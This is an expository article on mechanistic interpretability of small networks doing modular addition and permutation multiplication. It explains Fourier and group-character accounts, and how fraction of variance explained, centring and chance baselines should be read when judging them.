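# Variance explained and logit attribution as tests of Fourier and character accounts of neural networks

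## What do these networks compute, and how do Fourier modes and characters describe it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a trained neural network's weights and activations, what procedure the network carries out. Some of the most closely studied examples are tiny networks that do arithmetic, especially those that add two numbers modulo a third. Researchers have described these networks as computing with sine and cosine waves, and have extended the description to networks that multiply permutations, where functions called characters replace the waves. They usually support such a description with two figures. The fraction of variance explained measures how closely the description reproduces the numbers in the network or at its output, and logit attribution divides the output among the parts that the description names. Interpreting either figure requires understanding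 the tasks and a little mathematics.

### Modular addition

For a whole number p, the inputs a and b lie between 0 and p−1, and the right answer is the remainder of a+b after division by p, written a+b mod p. Clocks work this way with p = 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task with p = 113. Each input is a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a 1 in that number's position and 0 everywhere else. This format doesn't mark 7 as closer to 8 than to 90, so the network has to learn any order or circular arrangement of the numbers during training. An embedding matrix turns each one-hot vector into a list of 128 numbers. An attention layer then combines the information about a and b, and a layer of 512 neurons applies a ReLU, a function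 that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last matrices produce 113 numbers, one for each candidate answer c.

These raw scores are the logits. L(a,b,c) stands for the logit of candidate c on inputs a and b, and the logit table is the full array of them over all pairs and all candidates. The softmax function turns the logits for one pair into probabilities:

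probability of c = exp(L(a,b,c)) / Σⱼ exp(L(a,b,j))

With three candidates and logits of 5, 3 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 88%, 12% and under 1%. Adding the same number to all three logits leaves these probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The network is right when the margin, the logit of the correct answer minus the largest logit of a wrong answer, is positive. If the first candidate is correct, the margin here is 2. Training lowers the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, averaged over the training pairs.

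Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon fitted those pairs perfectly but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the data, a late jump called grokking. Memorised answers could not have produced this jump, so the network must contain some general procedure for adding.

### Waves on p points

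The proposed procedure uses the discrete Fourier basis, which is easiest to see with p = 5. A function on five points is just a list of five numbers, and the basis consists of five particular lists:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cos(2πx/5) | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| sin(2πx/5) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |
| cos(4πx/5) | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
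| sin(4πx/5) | 0 | 0.59 | −0.95 | 0.95 | −0.59 |

The first cosine and sine complete one cycle over the five points (frequency k = 1), and the second pair completes two (k = 2). There is no third frequency because, on whole numbers, k = 3 gives the same cosine as k = 2 and the same sine with its sign flipped. By the same reasoning, any odd p has (p−1)/2 frequencies, so p = 113 has 56.

Every list of five numbers is a weighted sum of these five rows in exactly one way, and the discrete Fourier transform finds the weights. The rows are also orthogonal, which means that the entry-by-entry products of any two different rows add up to zero, so we can calculate the weight of one row without knowing the others.

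The list (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), a spike at zero, equals one fifth of the constant row plus two fifths of each cosine row. An adder that gave the right answer a logit of 1 and every other candidate 0 would produce such a spike, shifted to the right answer, and a spike contains every frequency in equal measure. But in the transformer Nanda and colleagues studied, only five of the 56 frequencies mattered to the output: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these the key frequencies. Retraining from other random starting weights gave other key frequencies, three or four each time.

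### The Fourier algorithm

Nanda and colleagues call their proposed procedure Fourier multiplication. Take one key frequency k and write w for 2πk/p.

The first step replaces a with cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b with cos(wb) and sin(wb). The embedding matrix can do this as a lookup table, because a one-hot input selects one column and the columns can hold any values, including sines and cosines. Geometrically, this step maps the number a to the point on a circle at angle wa.

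The second step adds the two angles by means of the school identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The reduction mod p needs no separate step, because adding p to a+b adds 2πk to the angle, which is k full turns and leaves the point where it was. The products are harder. A weight matrix can only scale and add, so another part of the network has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies one input-dependent quantity by another. A neuron that squares its input can also do it, since it turns u+v into u² + 2uv + v², which contains the product uv. ReLU neurons do this more approximately.

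In the third step each candidate c gets the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the score is a weighted sum of the two values from the second step, which the final matrices can compute. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The fourth step adds the scores from all the key frequencies.

Here is the whole thing for p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, where the right answer is 2:

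| candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| score from k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| score from k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Either wave alone ranks the correct answer first, by a margin of 0.69. Adding the two waves raises the margin to 2.5, because both peak at c = 2 and they have opposite signs at every other value of c.

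With p = 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the closest wrong ones. For any frequency, some wrong candidate scores cos(2π/113), about 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. For k = 14, these wrong candidates are 8 places to either side of the right answer. Nanda and colleagues point out that the wave with k = 35 is −0.990 at that distance, so adding it rules them out. At a distance of 16 places both waves are high (0.994 and 0.961), but the wave with k = 52 is negative there and lowers the total. A handful of well-spread frequencies is enough to leave one clear peak.

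Some networks use all the frequencies. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a simpler network with p = 23, one hidden layer and 512 neurons. Each neuron settled on a single frequency, and between them the neurons covered all 11. For an idealised version, with squaring neurons spread evenly over frequencies and phases, He and colleagues proved what the logits look like: a constant, a peak at a+b mod p, and two false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b mod p. The false peaks come from the way the neurons multiply. After the other terms cancel, what survives at each frequency is the score cos(w(a+b−c)) times an extra factor cos²(w(a−b)/2), and multiplying this out gives

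½cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼cos(w(2b−c))

Such a network gives the correct answer on every input because the peak at that answer is always the highest. But its output also contains something that the four-step algorithm does not account for.

### From numbers to permutations

Addition modulo p is an example of a group. A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into a third. It has an identity element e, which leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. For addition modulo p, the identity is 0 and the inverse of c is −c.

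The permutations of five objects form another group, S₅, which has 5·4·3·2·1 = 120 elements. Multiplying two permutations means carrying out one after the other. The product ab means b first and then a, and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same convention. The order can change the result. For example, swapping the first two letters of the row ABCDE and then reversing the row gives EDCAB, while reversing the row first and then swapping the first two letters gives DECBA.

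In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on this kind of multiplication, which they call group composition. The network takes two elements a and b and must output their product ab. For S₅, each permutation is encoded as a one-hot vector of length 120. The two inputs have separate embeddings because their order matters, and these feed a hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, followed by an output layer of 120 logits.

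Permutations have no angles, so what could replace the sines and cosines? The answer is matrices. A representation ρ assigns to every group element g a square matrix ρ(g) in such a way that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h), so that multiplying matrices mirrors multiplying group elements. The obvious one for S₅ uses 5×5 matrices of zeros and ones that shuffle the entries of a list of five numbers. But this representation comes apart. Shuffling never changes a list whose five entries are equal, so one direction in the five-dimensional space just sits there, and the matrices really act on the four dimensions that remain. A representation that does not come apart any further is irreducible, or an irrep. S₅ has seven:

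| Irrep | Dimension d | d² | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| trivial | 1 | 1 | sends every permutation to 1 |
| sign | 1 | 1 | +1 for an even number of swaps, −1 for an odd number |
| standard | 4 | 16 | what remains of the shuffling matrices |
| standard ⊗ sign | 4 | 16 | the standard matrices times the sign |
| 5d_a | 5 | 25 | a five-dimensional irrep |
| 5d_b | 5 | 25 | another five-dimensional irrep |
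| 6d | 6 | 36 | the largest |

The squares of the irreps' dimensions add up to 120, the size of the group, because the entries of the irreps' matrices form a basis for all functions on S₅. Each entry of a d×d matrix is a function on the group, so an irrep of dimension d contributes d² functions. The 120 functions from all seven irreps are the S₅ equivalent of sines and cosines.

The character of a representation, χ(g), is the trace of ρ(g), the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace of a shuffling matrix is the number of objects that stay in place, so the standard character is that number minus one. It is 4 for the identity and 2 for a single swap.

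### Composition by way of characters

Chughtai and colleagues propose that the networks use an algorithm they name group composition via representations, or GCR. For a given irrep ρ it runs as follows:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, take the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the character χ(abc⁻¹), and use it as the score.

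The third step is again a weighted sum, here of the entries of ρ(ab) with the entries of ρ(c⁻¹) as weights. If the network uses several irreps, it adds their scores.

The correct answer, c = ab, has the largest logit because it makes abc⁻¹ the identity, where every character takes its maximum value. In a group of n elements, the nth power of any element g is the identity, so the nth power of ρ(g) is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of ρ(g) are therefore numbers whose nth power is 1, so they all have absolute value 1. The character at g is the trace of ρ(g), which is the sum of its d eigenvalues. It cannot exceed d, and it equals d only if every eigenvalue is 1, which makes ρ(g) the identity matrix.

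There is a catch in that last clause, because some irreps send other elements to the identity matrix as well. The sign sends all 60 even permutations to 1. Used alone, it gives the top score to 60 of the 120 candidates, and the network could do no better than guess among them. The right answer wins outright only under a faithful representation, one that gives different elements different matrices. The standard irrep is faithful. The next table sorts all 120 candidates by the kind of permutation that abc⁻¹ is, and gives their scores under the standard irrep, the sign, and the two added with equal weight (a 3-cycle moves three objects round in a ring, and so on):

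| abc⁻¹ | Candidates | Standard | Sign | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| identity (c is right) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| one swap | 10 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| two separate swaps | 15 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3-cycle | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3-cycle and a swap | 20 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 4-cycle | 30 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 5-cycle | 24 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

With the standard irrep alone, the correct answer scores 2 higher than the next-best candidates, which are the ten that are one swap away. Adding the sign lowers the scores of those ten and widens the margin to 3, although the sign can't solve the task by itself. The waves with k = 14 and k = 35 complement each other in the same way.

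Modular addition turns out to be a special case. Its basic representations are rotations: ρ(x) is the 2×2 matrix that turns the plane by the angle wx. The diagonal of this matrix holds cos(wx) twice, so the character is 2cos(wx). On this group abc⁻¹ means a+b−c, and therefore

χ(abc⁻¹) = 2cos(w(a+b−c))

which is the Fourier score up to a factor of two. Each frequency is an irrep, and Fourier multiplication is GCR on a group of clock positions. (Over the complex numbers each rotation splits into two one-dimensional irreps, which is how many mathematical papers count them. For real-valued networks the two always come as a pair.)

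Some theory suggests that irreps are a natural thing to look for. In a second paper, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that for any finite group, training drives each neuron of a two-layer network towards a single irrep or a conjugate pair. Their proof assumes squaring neurons, training on the complete multiplication table, and an approximation to the loss that holds while the logits are small. It doesn't settle what ReLU networks do under ordinary training. Stander and colleagues arrived at a different mechanism for the same permutation task.

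### Every input on one table

Addition modulo 113 and permutation multiplication are useful tasks to study because they have few enough inputs to test them all. There are 113·113 = 12,769 pairs to add and 120·120 = 14,400 pairs of permutations to multiply, so a researcher can run the network on every pair and record the complete logit table, which has 1,442,897 entries for addition and 1,728,000 for permutations. Measures computed from such a table have no sampling error, and the right answer for every pair is known beforehand. Neither is true of a language model. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took much manual effort and that their measures fit only small networks trained on modular addition.

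With the whole table in hand, the descriptions become claims that one can check. The Fourier account of the network with p = 113 amounts to the formula

L(a,b,c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a+b−c))

with five frequencies and five adjustable weights αₖ to stand in for more than 1.4 million numbers. The GCR account of a network trained on S₅ likewise makes its table a weighted sum of at most six characters, since the trivial one adds the same amount to every candidate and softmax ignores it. No trained network fits such a formula to the last digit. How much of the network, then, does the description account for?

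## How is the fraction of variance explained calculated, and what score would be surprising?

The fraction of variance explained, or FVE, compares the errors of a description with the errors of the crudest description possible, which predicts the same average value for every entry. Write L for an entry of the logit table, L̂ for the value that the description predicts there, and "mean" for the average of the table. Then

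FVE = 1 − Σ(L − L̂)² / Σ(L − mean)²

where both sums run over all input pairs and all candidate answers. A perfect description scores 1, or 100%, and a description no better than the average scores 0. Statisticians know the same quantity as R².

### Fitting one wave

Take p = 5 again, and an adder that always gives the right answer a logit of 1 and every other candidate 0. Suppose the description is the average, 0.2, plus a single wave with k = 1 and weight 0.4. For any one pair of inputs it does this:

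| a+b−c mod 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| description | 0.60 | 0.32 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.32 |
| error | 0.40 | −0.32 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.32 |

The squared errors add up to 0.4. The squared deviations of the logits from 0.2 add up to 0.64 + 4·0.04 = 0.8, so the FVE is 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 50%. Every other pair has the same sums, so the FVE for the whole table is also 50%. Adding the wave with k = 2 raises the FVE to 100%, because a spike on five points is the sum of a constant and these two waves.

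The weight 0.4 comes from least squares, the rule of choosing the weight that makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible. Let f be the predicted pattern, here the cosine, and let L now stand for the logits with their mean subtracted. With weight α the squared errors add up to

Σ(L − αf)² = ΣL² − 2αΣLf + α²Σf²

which is smallest at α = ΣLf / Σf². In the example ΣLf = 1 and Σf² = 2.5, so α = 0.4. Putting this α back into the definition gives

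FVE = (ΣLf)² / (ΣL² · Σf²) = r²

where r is the correlation between the logits and the pattern. For the example this is 1/(0.8 · 2.5), which is 50% once more.

Fixing the same cosine's weight at 1 instead of fitting it would give an FVE of −62.5%, because the predicted wave would be far too tall. Fitting the weight rules out negative scores, but it means the FVE tests only the shape of the pattern and not its size. Nanda and colleagues fitted the five weights αₖ of their Fourier formula by ordinary least squares on the complete table for p = 113, and the fit explained 95% of the variance.

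### When the shares add

With two patterns f₁ and f₂, the squared error has the terms above for each pattern, plus a cross term 2α₁α₂Σf₁f₂. If the patterns are orthogonal, the cross term is zero because Σf₁f₂ is zero. Each weight is then the same as if its pattern were fitted alone, and the FVE of the pair is r₁² + r₂². If the patterns overlap, adding the squared correlations counts the overlap twice, so the sum does not equal the FVE.

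Characters of different irreps are orthogonal, by a theorem due to Schur. The theorem concerns sums over the group, but it carries over to the logit table directly. For a fixed pair a and b, the element abc⁻¹ takes every value in the group exactly once as c runs through the candidates, so summing along one row of the table is the same as summing over the group. For the sign and standard characters of S₅ one can check this by hand. Multiply the two characters for each kind of permutation, multiply by the number of such permutations, and add:

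4 − 20 + 0 + 20 + 20 + 0 − 24 = 0

The terms are in this order: identity, one swap, two separate swaps, 3-cycle, 3-cycle plus a swap, 4-cycle, 5-cycle. Waves of different frequencies are orthogonal for the same reason.

This makes it possible to check a published figure from two others. In the S₅ network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the logit table has a correlation (which they call logit similarity) of 0.509 with the sign character and 0.767 with the standard character. The squares, 0.259 and 0.588, add up to 0.847, and Chughtai and colleagues report that the two characters together explain 84.8% of the variance. Rounding the correlations to three decimals can account for the difference of a tenth of a percentage point. The correlations and the 84.8% are therefore the same measurement in two forms and don't count as separate pieces of evidence.

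### Which mean to subtract

Adding a constant to all the logits of one pair doesn't change the softmax probabilities, but it does change the FVE. If we add 1 to all five logits for 10 of the 25 pairs in the adder for p = 5, the variance per entry grows from 0.16 to 0.40, because some rows of the table now have a higher mean than others. Waves in a+b−c can't capture differences between row means, since each wave averages zero along every row. The two waves that explained 100% of the variance now explain 40%.

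Subtracting each pair's own mean from its logits removes these constants and restores the score to 100%. Chughtai and colleagues centre their logits this way to prevent the opposite error, in which a constant inflates the score. This happens when a description includes a constant term and the logits aren't centred, because matching their overall level then counts as explained variance. For example, if we add 10 to every logit of the small adder and divide the squared errors by ΣL² without centring, predicting 10.2 for every logit scores 99.8%.

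Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, mistakenly left out the step of subtracting the mean when he calculated variance explained for the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M. He had replaced each activation vector with the centre of one of 4,096 clusters. Subtracting the mean lowered the variance explained by the centres from 89% to 86% in one layer and from 80% to 72% in the next.

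Another option is to subtract from each candidate c's logit its average over all input pairs. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid, 2026) uses a "pair-centered" variance of this sort to follow the five key frequencies through the training of Nanda and colleagues' network. The subtraction removes any constant bias toward particular answers, such as a logit for c = 7 that is slightly high for every input pair. Unlike a constant added to a whole row, this bias changes the probabilities. A sum of waves in a+b−c cannot describe the bias, so removing it either raises the score or leaves it unchanged.

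Scaling the logits has the opposite effects from shifting them. Doubling them all makes the probabilities much more extreme but leaves the FVE unchanged once the weights have doubled too.

### Ratios of sums and averages of ratios

The definition above divides the sum of all squared errors by the sum of all squared deviations. One could also divide separately for each input and then average the ratios. The difference has caused confusion in work on sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild another model's activations from a small number of active features. Heimersheim pointed out that researchers were using both formulas under the same name, and traced the averaged ratios to the software library SAELens and to *SAEBench*, a benchmark that comes with more than 200 sparse autoencoders.

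Suppose one input has a squared deviation of 100 and a squared error of 10, and another, close to the mean, has a squared deviation of 1 and a squared error of 0.9. Dividing the total squared error by the total squared deviation gives 10.9/101, so the FVE is 89%. Averaging the individual ratios, 0.1 and 0.9, gives 0.5 instead, so the FVE is 50%, because averaging gives inputs near the mean much more influence.

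Heimersheim considers the ratio of sums the sensible choice because its denominator is the variance of the data. For the autoencoders he compared, the two formulas gave roughly proportional results, but the factor differed between layers, so comparisons are fairly safe within a layer if everyone uses the same formula. At first, he compared his own clustering scores, calculated as a ratio of sums, with published autoencoder scores calculated by averaging ratios, and concluded that only autoencoders with more than 100 active features per input could match clustering. After he corrected the mismatch, clustering did about as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders and worse than the better ones.

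The two formulas give the same value for a logit table that depends only on abc⁻¹. Each pair's row then holds the same numbers in a different order, so all rows have the same variance. Trained networks satisfy this condition only approximately, so the formulas can give different values for them.

### Seen pairs, unseen pairs

Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs and Chughtai and colleagues on 40%, so the complete table mixes training pairs with pairs the network never saw. A network that still holds memorised answers may follow the description on the unseen pairs and depart from it on the training pairs, or the reverse, and a single score for the whole table would blur this difference. It is easy to compute the FVE separately on each set, and the characters' shares still add up on either one, because orthogonality holds within each pair's row of candidates and doesn't require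 all the pairs. Overfitting, the usual reason for using held-out data, isn't a concern here because five weights can't overfit 1.4 million logits.

### One pattern or a whole subspace

For the logits, the character account allows exactly one pattern per irrep, χ(abc⁻¹), with one adjustable weight. It allows more patterns for neurons and weight matrices. The neurons should contain the entries of ρ(ab), but each neuron can contain any combination of them. Chughtai and colleagues therefore measure how much of the neurons' variance lies in the space spanned by all those entries, which has 16 dimensions for the standard irrep. A space with more dimensions captures more variance by chance, so the same percentage is weaker evidence.

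*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) uses a very wide subspace. Its "Fourier fraction" is the share of the hidden neurons' variance that lies in functions of a+b, of any frequency. After the mean is removed, these functions span p−1 of the p²−1 available dimensions, so random activations would score 1/(p+1) on average, or 3.1% at p = 31.

The top of the scale moves too. A neuron that squares cos(wa) + cos(wb) produces

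1 + ½cos(2wa) + ½cos(2wb) + cos(w(a+b)) + cos(w(a−b))

and of these waves only cos(w(a+b)) counts towards the Fourier fraction. The variance of a wave is proportional to the square of its coefficient, so the share is 1/(¼ + ¼ + 1 + 1) = 2/5. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan note that even the network with the largest possible margin, in a version of the task with squaring neurons, scores 2/5 for this reason. Their own ReLU networks at p = 31 had a Fourier fraction of only about 12% when they were already adding more than 90% of the unseen pairs correctly. On this measure 12% is four times the chance level, and 40% is as good as an ideal network gets.

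### Variance or norm

Some results give the size of the residual as a norm, the square root of a sum of squares. A residual with 10% of the norm has 1% of the squared norm, so the FVE is 99%. Nanda and colleagues use both conventions within a few paragraphs. They approximate the matrix that leads from the neurons to the logits with ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, and the residual has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. For the logits, they report 95% of the variance explained, which leaves a residual of 5%. In squared terms the two residuals are 0.003% and 5%, a factor of more than 1,600, and as norms they are 0.55% and 22%. Comparing 0.55% directly with 5% mixes the two conventions and makes the logits appear to fit only about nine times worse.

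At an FVE of 95%, the part of the logits that the five cosines miss is still about 22% as large as the logits. Whether it changes any answers depends on the margins, which aren't used to calculate the FVE. For the S₅ network, with an FVE of 84.8%, the missed part is 39% as large as the logits.

### What a network without the structure would score

A score of 85% or 95% is hard to interpret without knowing what score to expect from a network that does not rely on a small set of frequencies or irreps. For toy tasks, we can calculate that expected score exactly. The baselines below are such calculations, not experimental results.

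The weakest comparison is with random numbers, because any network that adds correctly has a highly ordered table, whatever its method. The highest logit in every row is at a+b mod p. In a table of N random numbers, a pattern chosen in advance captures on average 1/N of the variance. With each pair's mean subtracted, the table for p = 113 has 113·113·112 = 1,430,128 independent entries, so five patterns would capture about 0.00035% of the variance if the entries were random. Nanda and colleagues stress how few five directions are compared with the table's 113³ entries.

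A better comparison is an exact lookup table, with a logit of 1 for the right answer and 0 for everything else. A network could produce one by memorising every sum. How much of this table do the waves explain? Take one pair of inputs. The squared deviations of its 113 logits from their mean add up to 112/113. The squares of a cosine wave add up to 113/2. Multiplying the logits by the wave and adding gives 1, because only the right answer contributes and every wave has the value 1 there. The squared correlation is therefore

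r² = 1 / (112/113 · 113/2) = 2/112 = 1/56

The result doesn't depend on the frequency. All 56 frequencies take equal shares, and any five of them explain 5/56 = 8.9%.

For S₅ the same steps give squared deviations of 119/120, a sum of 120 for the squares of any irreducible character, and a product of χ(e) = d, the dimension of the irrep. Hence r² = d²/119. The sign takes 1/119 and the standard irrep 16/119, together 17/119 or 14.3%. The next table sets these shares beside those of the trained network, taken from its squared correlations:

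| Pattern | Exact lookup table | Trained S₅ network |
|---|---|---|
| sign | 0.8% | 25.9% |
| standard | 13.4% | 58.8% |
| standard ⊗ sign | 13.4% | 0% |
| 5d_a | 21.0% | 0% |
| 5d_b | 21.0% | 0% |
| 6d | 30.3% | 0% |
| not a character | 0% | 15.3% |

Perfect accuracy does not by itself produce a high score. A flawless adder can score 8.9% on an account with five frequencies, and a flawless multiplier of permutations can score 14.3% on an account with the sign and standard irreps. The trained networks' scores of 95% and 84.8% therefore come from something more specific than accuracy. The clearest example is the sign irrep, which explains less than 1% of the variance in an exact lookup table but more than a quarter in the trained network.

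The baseline rises with the number of patterns, so the same score can be much more surprising when there are fewer patterns. Chughtai and colleagues trained several networks to add modulo 113. One transformer has three key frequencies, which explain 96.9% of the variance in its logits, while the lookup table would score 5.4% with three frequencies. One network without attention has 15 key frequencies, which explain 92.7%, while the lookup table would score 26.8% with that many.

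With all the frequencies in the fit, the lookup table scores 100%, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures only how far the logits depend on a+b−c alone. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) fits the full logit table to the trigonometric basis in a+b−c for networks trained with three different learning rules. The fit explained 57% of the variance for the reference rule, 42% for one alternative and 90% for the other. Adding functions to a least-squares fit can never lower its score, so the experiment included a noise control. Adding the functions of a rival account of modular addition raised the explained variance by 0.1 percentage points for pure noise and by at most 0.12 points for the trained networks.

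The weights of any trained network might also look concentrated on a few frequencies after a Fourier transform. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) helps check this with a transformer trained on multiplication modulo a prime. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is replaced by an exponent. Modulo 5, for instance, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are the powers 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³, so multiplying 2 by 4 means adding the exponents 1 and 2 to get 2³, which is 3. The right Fourier transform for this task therefore uses waves over the exponents rather than over the numbers in their ordinary order.

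A transform applied to the wrong structure evidently doesn't create peaks. In the wrong basis, the embedding's energy (the squared size of its Fourier components) was spread almost evenly, with a Gini coefficient of 0.071, where 0 is perfectly even. In the right basis, four frequencies stood out and the coefficient was 0.579. Of the 512 neurons, 496 had more than 85% of their energy at a single frequency in the right basis, and none did in the wrong one.

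Exact calculations like these aren't possible for language models, where a crude method can score surprisingly well. Heimersheim had thought that sparse autoencoders' ability to compress 512 dimensions into about 100 active features and still explain most of the variance was fairly solid evidence for them. But his clusters explained 72% to 87% of the variance using only one label per activation, chosen from 4,096 or 16,384. He concluded that the comparison was not evidence for or against the autoencoders.

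### Picking the frequencies after looking

The 8.9% baseline holds for five frequencies named in advance, which is impossible here because the frequencies change with the random starting weights. For their additional networks, Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the matrix from neurons to logits and took the frequencies with non-trivial coefficients. This is a little safer than choosing the frequencies that fit the logits best, but it is not independent of the logits, since the matrix produces them. Chughtai and colleagues choose from the logits directly and count an irrep as key if its correlation with them exceeds 0.005. A correlation of 0.005 explains only 0.0025% of the variance, but it is about six times the typical correlation of a character with a table of random numbers of the same size, roughly 0.0008.

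The choice of frequencies makes no difference for an exact lookup table, because all the frequencies have equal shares of the variance, but it matters when the shares are uneven. Suppose a table depends only on a+b−c, and its 113 values are drawn at random from a bell curve. If the sine and cosine of each frequency are counted together, the variance divides among the 56 frequencies like the lengths of a stick broken at 55 random points. The largest share is expected to be (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/56)/56, or 8.2%. The expected second-largest share leaves out the first term of the sum, which gives 6.4%, and each later share leaves out one more term. The five largest shares are expected to total 30%, compared with 8.9% for five frequencies chosen blindly. For 15 frequencies, the totals are 61% and 26.8%.

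Looking at the data before choosing components can more than triple the baseline, but it can't raise 30% to 95%, so Nanda and colleagues' result is still well above what chance would give. The 92.7% for the network with 15 key frequencies is also above the corrected baseline, by a smaller margin. In S₅ there are only six irreps to choose from, and the best two, the six-dimensional irrep and either of the five-dimensional ones, explain 51% of the variance for a lookup table. The trained network's 84.8% is well above that.

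Selection also affects comparisons with random controls. Fuentes and colleagues measured how strongly the network distorts angles when an input moves within the plane of a key frequency, with 0 meaning no distortion. The median distortion was between 0.302 and 0.435 for the five key frequencies. The typical plane among 20 random ones had a distortion of 0.697, although three of the 20 fell within the range of the key frequencies. A rank test on these numbers gives p = 0.00045. Fuentes and colleagues call the comparison only descriptive, because the key frequencies were chosen for their role in the network.

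## How much do a few frequencies account for in networks that do arithmetic?

The first detailed measurements date from 2023 and concern the transformer that adds modulo 113. The Fourier algorithm makes a prediction for every stage of the computation, not only for the logits, so Nanda and colleagues fitted waves to almost every part of the network:

| Part of the network | What the fit has to explain | Description | Result |
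|---|---|---|---|
| attention heads | how each head divides its attention, over all pairs | one frequency per head | 97.9% to 99.1% of the variance |
| neurons | each neuron's activation, over all pairs | polynomial of degree two at one frequency | over 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons |
| neuron-to-logit map | the entries of a matrix | ten waves over the candidates | residual under 0.55% of the norm |
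| weighted sums of neurons | ten functions of a and b, over all pairs | one wave in a+b for each | 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance |
| logits | the complete logit table | five cosines | 95% of the variance |

The five key frequencies are k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The embedding has a sixth strong frequency, which the later stages hardly use.

### What each score is a fraction of

Each attention head divides its attention between a and b, so one function, the share that goes to a, describes its behaviour on all 12,769 pairs. Nanda and colleagues approximated this share by

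0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

The fit is excellent for all four heads, but only two, at k = 35 and k = 52, multiply waves together. The other two both have k = 42, with nearly opposite values of α (0.27 and −0.26), and they pass on almost the same information. When the network adds their outputs, the effect of the attention pattern nearly cancels, leaving an amplified copy of the embedding's key frequencies. The neurons do the multiplication at k = 14, 41 and 42. An attention pattern can therefore score 98% and have almost no effect on the result.

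For a neuron, the fit has to explain its activation on the same pairs. A polynomial of degree two in cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) has at most 12 independent terms besides the constant, out of 12,768 dimensions, so random activations would score about 0.1%. To see what a good neuron would score, take an idealised one that applies a ReLU to cos(wa) + cos(wb). A short calculation divides its variance as follows:

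| Component | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| cos(wa) and cos(wb) | 74.5% |
| cos(w(a+b)) | 10.9% |
| cos(w(a−b)) | 10.9% |
| cos(2wa) and cos(2wb) | 2.4% |
| overtones from the corner in the ReLU | 1.4% |

All rows but the last belong to the polynomial and add up to 98.6%, so a threshold of 85% is fairly lenient. But only the second row helps with addition. The same neuron scores 98.6% when tested for a single frequency and about 11% when tested for dependence on a+b. This is probably why Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measured a Fourier fraction of only about 12% in ReLU networks that added well.

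The output weights separate the useful part from the rest. The neuron-to-logit map has 113 rows and 512 columns, and its score concerns these weights alone, with no inputs involved. With a random matrix, the ten waves (a cosine and a sine for each key frequency) would leave a residual with about 95% of the norm, not 0.55%. Each of the ten waves comes with a list of 512 weights, one per neuron, and so defines a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. If the network follows the Fourier algorithm, this sum should be a multiple of cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)). For the cosine at k = 14, Nanda and colleagues found

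44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb)

plus smaller terms. The school identity requires the two coefficients to be equal and opposite, and they very nearly are. The single wave 44.1 cos(w(a+b)) explains 93.2% of the variance, the lowest of the ten scores. The slight difference between the coefficients costs only about 0.01% of the variance, so almost all of the missing 6.8% is in the smaller terms.

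Neurons with a tenth of their variance in the right wave add up to sums with over 90% of their variance there because the neurons differ in phase. In the weighted sum, the parts that depend on a alone, on b alone or on a−b largely cancel, while the parts that depend on a+b reinforce each other.

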